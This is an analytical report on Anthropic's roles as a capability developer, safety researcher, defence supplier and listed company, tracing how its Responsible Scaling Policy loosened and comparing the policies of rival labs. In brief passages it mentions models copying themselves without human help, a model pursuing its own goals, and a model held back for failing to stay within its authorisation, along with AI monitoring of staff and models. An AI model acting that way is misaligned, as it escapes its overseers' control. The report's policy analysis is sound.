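# Can one frontier AI lab do capability research, safety research and defence work and answer to public shareholders without conflict?

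## The four roles and the ways they can conflict

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is one of a handful, and its main American rivals are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now trains some of the world's most capable models, studies their dangers, has sold models to the US military and has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. Whether one company can do all four without one duty damaging another is an open question, but the events of 2025 and 2026 offer a good deal of evidence.

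On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Nasdaq exchange in New York that the company would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He said it "will not bend" to business or political pressure and that the money from the share sale only strengthened its resolve (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). In a longer text circulated by Anthropic, which appears in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei added that the company would have to move more of the talent that built its models to checking that they are safe.

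He had made a similar promise in a September 2025 Mint profile, *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, saying that Anthropic would speak its mind "regardless of what the cost is". The new promise is far more expensive to keep because it covers what the company will build and when, rather than what it will say.

Anthropic's lawyers were more guarded in the company's filing for investors. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), quotes the line "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies selling shares write this sort of disclaimer about nearly everything, so it is weak evidence of bad faith. Still, Amodei's promise was unconditional, and the filing, for which the company is legally answerable, does not promise success.

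### What a company needs for each role

Capability research aims to make models able to do more. A lab needs vast computing power for it, and needs it soon, because its rivals are training their next models too. Amodei explained the economics on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 with an invented example, which appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. Suppose a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. If the lab also spends $1 billion in 2024 on training the successor, it ends that year $800 million down, even though the first model has paid for itself. The company keeps losing money on profitable models for as long as each new one costs several times what the last one brought in. By the time it listed, Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to the Khaleej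 Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm models could do, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intent. Safety researchers need access to the models and the freedom to publish bad news, and somebody must have the power to delay a release because of what they find. Labs set out part of this in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the lab treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Labs also tend to publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added.

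Defence supply means selling models to the military and intelligence agencies. These customers want a product that works when they need it, a supplier that can keep secrets, and control over how they use what they buy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reported that in October 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, and Claude was already running in classified settings through partners such as the software contractor Palantir. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the military disagreed about control over use, specifically for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic rejected the military's contract terms, and the government blacklisted its technology.

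A publicly listed company must tell investors the truth about anything material, which in securities law means important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. This duty starts with the prospectus, a document the company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus describes the business, the accounts, the people in charge and the "risk factors", meaning whatever could harm an investment in the company. The company is responsible for the contents, and the SEC does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

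Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained how a PBC differs from an ordinary company in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC might have had to weigh more than the price. However, a duty to balance safety against profit allows directors to choose safety without requiring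 them to do so.

### Which labs combine which roles

Anthropic has had all four roles since 19 November, though the blacklisting and the court fight that followed have damaged its defence role. OpenAI has three, since it does both kinds of research and has reached an agreement with the Pentagon but has no public shareholders yet. Like Anthropic, it is a PBC. It filed preliminary papers with the SEC in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had put off the listing. Euronews (2026) reported that it might wait until 2027.

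The other two labs are part of larger listed companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google first sold shares to the public in 2004. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI before listing in June 2026. Google and xAI have also each reached agreement with the Pentagon, so by a strict count they had all four roles before Anthropic did. The Khaleej Times called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, but that is true only among companies whose whole business is a frontier lab.

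That difference affects disclosure. A three-month delay to a new model might be a small item for Alphabet, which has a huge advertising business, and its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors need no special notice. For Anthropic's shareholders, the same delay could be the most important fact of the year. Public investors will therefore press harder on safety decisions at Anthropic than at DeepMind, and they will probably learn more about Anthropic's decisions.

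### Four kinds of conflict

The most obvious conflicts are over resources. A chip training the next model cannot run safety experiments on the current one at the same time, and engineers and time in the schedule must also be divided between the two.

Conflicts over incentives are harder to spot because nobody has to give an order. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average. If an employee finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, reporting it could make her and all her colleagues poorer. The company faces a similar pressure. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit noted in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. By the time a model is finished, the company has already spent most of what it will ever spend on it, and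 the model earns nothing until it is released. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic has softened a finding, but it gives outsiders no reason to assume that nobody has.

A company's legal duties can also conflict, when what it owes one party is incompatible with what it owes another. Conflicts over information arise when people inside the company know something that people outside need, but have a legitimate reason to keep quiet. For example, publishing the details of a security flaw would help attackers, but saying nothing would leave customers and investors trusting a system they shouldn't.

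A company can manage most of these conflicts. It can reserve a share of its computing power for safety work, limit when staff may sell shares, or tell customers about a security flaw but withhold the details until engineers have fixed it. Each of these measures lets the company meet both of the conflicting duties at least partly.

Sometimes no arrangement can reconcile a lab's commitments. Suppose its usage policy forbids fully autonomous weapons, and a government customer insists on an any-lawful-use term, which would let it use the model for any purpose the law allows. If the law allows such weapons, the lab cannot honour both the policy and the term. It can change the policy, negotiate an exception in the contract, or decline the sale. The lab needs to notice such a conflict before signing, because afterwards every way out breaks a promise to somebody.

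A company that does classified work must tell investors what is material, but it must not reveal secrets. SEC rules keep classified information out of public filings, so the company can formally meet both duties. This leaves investors worse off, because they own shares in a business that is partly hidden from them.

### The six pairs of roles

Four roles make six pairs, and each pair can do the company harm or good.

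Capability research and safety research use the same chips and the same scarce people, so a hurried lab will be tempted to give safety research too little of both. But nobody can study how a very capable model misbehaves without having one, and a model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product.

Capability research and defence supply conflict mostly in practical ways. A lab likes to replace its models every few months, whereas a military user who has tested one version on a closed network may want to keep it. The benefit to the lab is a customer with a large budget and unusually demanding problems.

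Capability research fits poorly with a public listing because the costs come years before the returns, and shareholders can lose patience in between. But a listing also provides money for the research. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its listing and a further $26 billion through a private placement.

Safety research and defence work conflict when the lab's staff judge a model too unreliable for a use that the customer considers lawful and urgent. Defence work can also help safety research, because government specialists know things about weapons that a private lab cannot know, and they can say whether a model's answers about weapons are dangerous.

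A public listing could put safety research in conflict with the share price. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that are bad for the bottom line, "the stock price will react", and investors will then have reasons to put pressure on the company. On the other hand, a listed company that misleads investors about its safety work risks being sued. Gadinis expects a listing to make much more information public, partly because companies want investors to trust them. A reputation for caution can also attract customers. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited that reputation with helping the company win over big business, at a time when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. But this benefit comes from the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliability and resistance to misuse, and is little evidence that precautions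 against a disaster that has never happened would also attract them.

The last pair of roles is defence supply and a public listing. Classified work limits what a company can tell its investors, but a defence customer may pay for security that the lab needs anyway, and stolen models would be as bad for shareholders as for the Pentagon. Investors also suffer when the customer turns hostile. In March 2026, with Anthropic valued at $380 billion, Fortune (2026) warned that the government's move to designate it a "supply-chain risk" could have devastating consequences for its backers. About eight months later, the company sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Growth elsewhere seems to have outweighed any losses from the dispute. That is reassuring about this refusal, but we can infer little from it about how investors would fare after a refusal in a bad year.

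### A test for promises that cost something

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come if public benefit became costly. That idea can be applied to each case by asking whether the lab kept a stated safety commitment when doing so meant losing money, a contract or a lead over rivals, and whether an outsider could verify that it did.

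A promise helps the public judge whether a company is careful only if keeping it requires some sacrifice and outsiders can check that it was kept. A careless company can also keep and publicize a promise that requires no sacrifice. If only the company can tell whether it kept its word, the public still has to trust the company.

Outsiders may learn that a lab has held back without being able to check how much it gave up by doing so. In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic on X who had attacked Anthropic's safety record. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, he said that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months when it held back its Mythos models because of the hacking risk and at first let only cybersecurity defenders use them. Outsiders could see that access was limited, but the size of the lead,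 and so of the sacrifice, rests on Amodei's own estimate. According to the same report, Anthropic told investors in its filing that it had paused training of a next-generation flagship model for more than a month over security concerns. This is somewhat better evidence, because a false statement in a prospectus exposes the company to legal claims. It is still the company's own account, and readers cannot tell whether the engineers would have lost much of that month anyway.

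The word "stated" matters too, because a lab that rewrites a commitment shortly before it would have to honour it has not kept it, even if it never breaks the version in force. A drawback of judging labs by stated commitments is that a company that promises nothing can never fail. Anthropic has promised more than most and so has more chances to fall short. A fair comparison between labs has to count what each was willing to promise.

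### The case for one company and the case against

The argument for doing capability and safety research at the same company begins with access. The most dangerous behaviour, if it comes, will presumably appear first in the most capable models, and the companies that train those models decide who may examine them. Training them takes far more revenue than any charity or university has. According to this argument, people who want to do safety research on frontier models should therefore work at a company that builds and sells them.

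Amodei also claims that a lab that is both careful and commercially successful pushes its rivals to copy its precautions, which he describes as a "race to the top". According to Fortune (2025), he points out that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, hoping that others would follow, and that it shares its safety research as a public good. His argument rests on the belief that if careful people stay out, the frontier will belong to the "least cautious actors", as Mint's *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* quotes him. In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Amodei called his course "a middle way" between not building the technology and building it too fast.

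This is a serious argument for combining capability and safety research, but a much weaker one for adding defence work or public shareholders. Anthropic did not urgently need cash when it filed to list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June, though it also faced computing bills several times that size, which gave it a reason to list. A $200 million defence contract is also small beside revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The better reason for defence work is political. Amodei has said that the company's mission includes helping to secure American leadership in AI, but a reader who doubts that this makes AI safer has no reason to accept defence work on safety grounds.

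Those who would separate the roles argue that the people who decide whether a model is safe to release should not get rich when it is released. A shared sense of mission can create the same conflict as pay and shares. Former employees told the Mint columnist that staff at Anthropic feel they cannot question the company line. On this view, a lab with a famous safety team may even be worse than one without, because it adds another fast competitor to the AI race and makes the race look responsible.

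Some of the critics have worked at the labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. How many researchers share that view is unknown, and Adler has an interest in outside standards because he co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on listing day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build still more powerful ones without human help. David Hsu of the Wharton School made a more measured criticism to CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that the company wants investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

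The prospectus supports the critics to some extent. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, the promise from the Nasdaq stage to take "as long as is necessary" comes with a condition that Amodei did not mention there.

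Much of the disagreement is about access to models. The argument for combining the roles is that safety researchers need frontier models and somebody has to pay for them. Neither point means that the person who approves a release has to hold shares in the company. If outsiders could examine a model as thoroughly as employees can, a lab could keep its safety researchers and still leave the final decision on a release to someone with nothing to gain from it. No frontier lab has yet given an outsider that power, so for now the public has to rely on the labs' written promises, the oldest of which is Anthropic's.

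## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new texts for the research organisation GovAI.

In the policy, Anthropic promised not to go further with a model that reached a set level of dangerous ability until particular safeguards were in place. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs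 of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal them. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

Anthropic also wanted to stop a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It aimed for tests that would flag a model about a sixfold increase before it became dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous by the next.

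Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. If a test raised a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not, training could not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would also lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic also undertook to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", but the size of its computing commitments would make that much harder now.

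The policy took little account of competitors. In judging how dangerous a model was, Anthropic would compare it with tools such as search engines but not with other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a rival's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which, say, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

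Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

### How the promise loosened before 2026

The second version, which took effect in October 2024, widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The clause remained in version 2.2, the last text before the rewrite, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). To use it, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

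For 16 months, then, a footnote gave Anthropic a way out of its promise to pause, while the opening of the same document described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took that commitment at face value. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the policy meant that if Anthropic thought its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them" (quoted in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct this impression.

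Anthropic had to meet a higher safety level once under the old policy, in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models. These included filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is evidence that the policy changed what the company did, but weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice, because Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the rewrite that the safeguards' burden on its operations had been reasonable.

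In the same month Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people inside the company who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that its worry about weapons was that large numbers of users would get round a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through the product than through theft by an employee. That is plausible, but it is hard for outsiders to trust a company's compliance with a standard when the company changes that standard in the month it has to meet it.

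Anthropic also loosened a smaller commitment after missing it. In October 2024, it admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months, saying the old deadline had led to rushed work.

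### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had committed to do itself is now among its recommendations for the industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

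Anthropic has withdrawn its general promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, has acknowledged that moving away from implied promises to pause was its biggest change. The new version also recommends that the industry protect against theft by the most capable governments' hackers, which the old policy required of Anthropic at its higher thresholds. Anthropic has also dropped a requirement that would have applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It would then have had to set out a full case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to acceptable levels.

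Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promises about later, more dangerous models but kept its existing safeguards. The company commits to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do. The new version therefore did not make any model then on sale less safe.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant, and it decides for itself whether it still has one. Amodei says Anthropic was several months ahead of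 its rivals before it held back its Mythos models, but it is unclear whether that lead would qualify.

"Highly capable" also has a specific meaning. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the test is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but met neither test, would not trigger the promise to delay even if Anthropic were years ahead.

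A second clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and will delay until it can. Under a third clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at similar cost, but it need not delay anything in the meantime.

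Readers complained that the new text seemed to rule out pausing in any other case. In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases the appendix does not cover. Any company is free to pause its own work, so this is a statement of attitude rather than a commitment, and no one could show that Anthropic had broken it. It still has some value, since both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some training later in 2026.

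### What the Roadmap and Risk Reports add

In exchange, Anthropic promises to tell the public more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published list of goals for security, model behaviour, public policy and safeguards against misuse. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to develop a method of attacking the company's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

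By 2 April, Anthropic had already met two of the goals. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects on security and written an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, but Anthropic did replace the security goal with more detailed ones.

Risk Reports are the more important addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A system card describes only one model at its release. If Anthropic is going ahead partly because rivals are already imposing similar risks, the report must say so and explain the reasoning. When that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The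 Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects part of the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in February that none of its models had yet reached that point, though it was running trials of such reviews. Without regular outside review, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Since April the Trust has been able to demand a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which is an improvement. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead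 promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

### One model under each version

Suppose a model in training crosses a threshold, the required safeguards are six months away, and a rival has an equally capable model.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic stops training the model for six months. It keeps selling its older models and covers its costs from the reserves it promised to plan for. The rival changes this only if it amounts to an extreme emergency, which an ordinary American competitor with a good model does not.

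Version 2.2 gives the company more discretion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards. If no such measures exist, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection is missing. It must also pause training any model that is as capable until its security is adequate. But if a rival has crossed the threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic may lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledges the risk and lobbies for regulation.

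Under version 3.0, whether Anthropic must delay depends on the rival's precautions. This example assumes the threshold is the one for automated AI research, the only one the promises to delay cover. Anthropic has no lead, so the first clause does not apply. If the rival is careless, the second does not apply either, and Anthropic may continue at once. It would have to explain the decision in a Risk Report, which the board and the Trust would probably have to approve because its argument would rest largely on the rival's behaviour. If the rival is careful and there are no other competitors at that level, Anthropic must wait until it can match the rival's precautions.

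Suppose Anthropic has a three-month lead, treats it as significant, and begins a delay to work on safeguards that will take six months. After three months a rival catches up, so Anthropic's duty to wait lapses while the safeguards still need another three months of work.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do research on the most capable models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy itself, though, Anthropic concedes that a situation in which a lone pause has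 this result "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction when it withdrew the promise.

Anthropic gave other reasons that have less to do with competition. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests are too limited to show that it is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections in the old policy on its own. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which says that stopping top-priority operations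 by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible".

The thresholds also created a problem of incentives, because the company itself judges whether its model has crossed them. Williams and Freund point out that when crossing a threshold has severe consequences, a company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling out with confidence that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

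Critics reply that a promise to hold back is useful mainly when holding back would put the company at a disadvantage. If no rival is close, a pause does the company little harm, and a sensible company might pause anyway. A level rival gives a company a reason to cut corners, but version 3.0 removes the duty to delay in that situation unless the rival is careful. Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits a high risk and announces a release anyway is much easier to ignore.

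Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that a pause would have been such a powerful signal. He says it might have looked to others as though Anthropic had sabotaged itself with foolish promises and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He still criticises the rewrite harshly, describing it as Anthropic abandoning an attempt to govern itself. "The experiment is over," he writes. A commenter on the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that there was never much of an experiment, because what always mattered most was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now.

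Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came round to it, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. That seems right as a judgement of the two documents, but it is less reassuring about the company, since it assumes that Anthropic would have broken its promise. Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic broke the old policy by training or releasing a model the policy forbade. But the company said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where compliance would have become very burdensome. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise to pause before it was tested under conditions that made it hard to keep.

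### Was the Pentagon involved?

Anthropic released the rewritten policy the same day news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* covered the two together and called the combination arguably chilling. The next day, CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) also noted that both had happened in the same week, but attributed the policy change to competition.

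The evidence suggests it was a coincidence that Anthropic published its new RSP during its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic released the policy with a Roadmap and a first Risk Report, which it could hardly have produced in a few days of pressure. The new policy also gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in the company's separate rules for customers. Anthropic then refused the Pentagon's terms, which would have been unlikely if it had just weakened its safety policy to please the Pentagon. The company may have had its own reasons for publishing that day, but no dated source shows that the dispute shaped the text.

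### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had their own exceptions before the rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

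Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 text of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that it might not adopt them unless others did. This wording gives the company the most freedom of the three, because it doesn't specify what event would release the company from the precautions or what procedure the company must follow.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is now stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. If a rival is careless, OpenAI must stay more careful than that rival. Anthropic must maintain its existing ASL-3 protections but has no duty to stay ahead of the rival as the models become more dangerous. None of the three companies promises to stop if a competitor will not.

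### Who keeps score

Outsiders have tried to measure whether AI companies do what they say. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the eight promises that leading companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. They broke each promise into specific points and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

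A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but it may still have done so. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. The scores therefore measure openness at least as much as conduct, and a lab can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from published material and a company survey, and a panel of independent experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. On existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability, no company scored above a D.

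The Index came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and it grades the quality of a company's safety work more than its record of keeping promises. Neither project tested what a lab does when keeping a safety commitment would mean giving up a launch or a lead, because the labs had hardly faced that choice in public. Both also depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. A promise to give safety research a fixed share of a lab's computing power should be easier to check because the share is a number.

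## Safety research inside Anthropic and OpenAI: computing power, staff and independence

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

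OpenAI's promise was hard to check even though it included a number. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, which would soon be a much smaller share of its total as it grew. If its capacity grew tenfold, it could keep the promise with 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how quickly the team would get its share, so it could provide very little for a year and still claim that the rest was coming.

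OpenAI broke up the team after ten months, within days of Sutskever and Leike resigning in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's complaint is consistent with that account. OpenAI therefore seems to have broken a stated safety commitment when keeping it would have taken chips from other work, and the public found out only because people left and talked.

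OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's remaining members into its other research groups. When the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This suggests that safety findings can still affect a release at OpenAI. Spreading safety researchers through the company also puts them close to the people who train the models. But with the Superalignment team gone, outsiders can no longer ask what share of the chips it gets.

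### What Anthropic counted

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside them.

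Anthropic probably undercounted its safety work to some extent, because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, as Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An interpretability researcher might spend months studying one small model, while a single training run of a flagship model can occupy a very large number of chips. A lab with a third of its researchers on safety could therefore accurately report that safety research uses only about 6 per cent of its computing power.

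One week is a small sample, and the share would fall in a week with a big training run and rise in a quiet one. Evaluations are also partly a business expense. Anthropic would need to test its models even if it cared only about its reputation, since a company has to find out what its product does before customers do.

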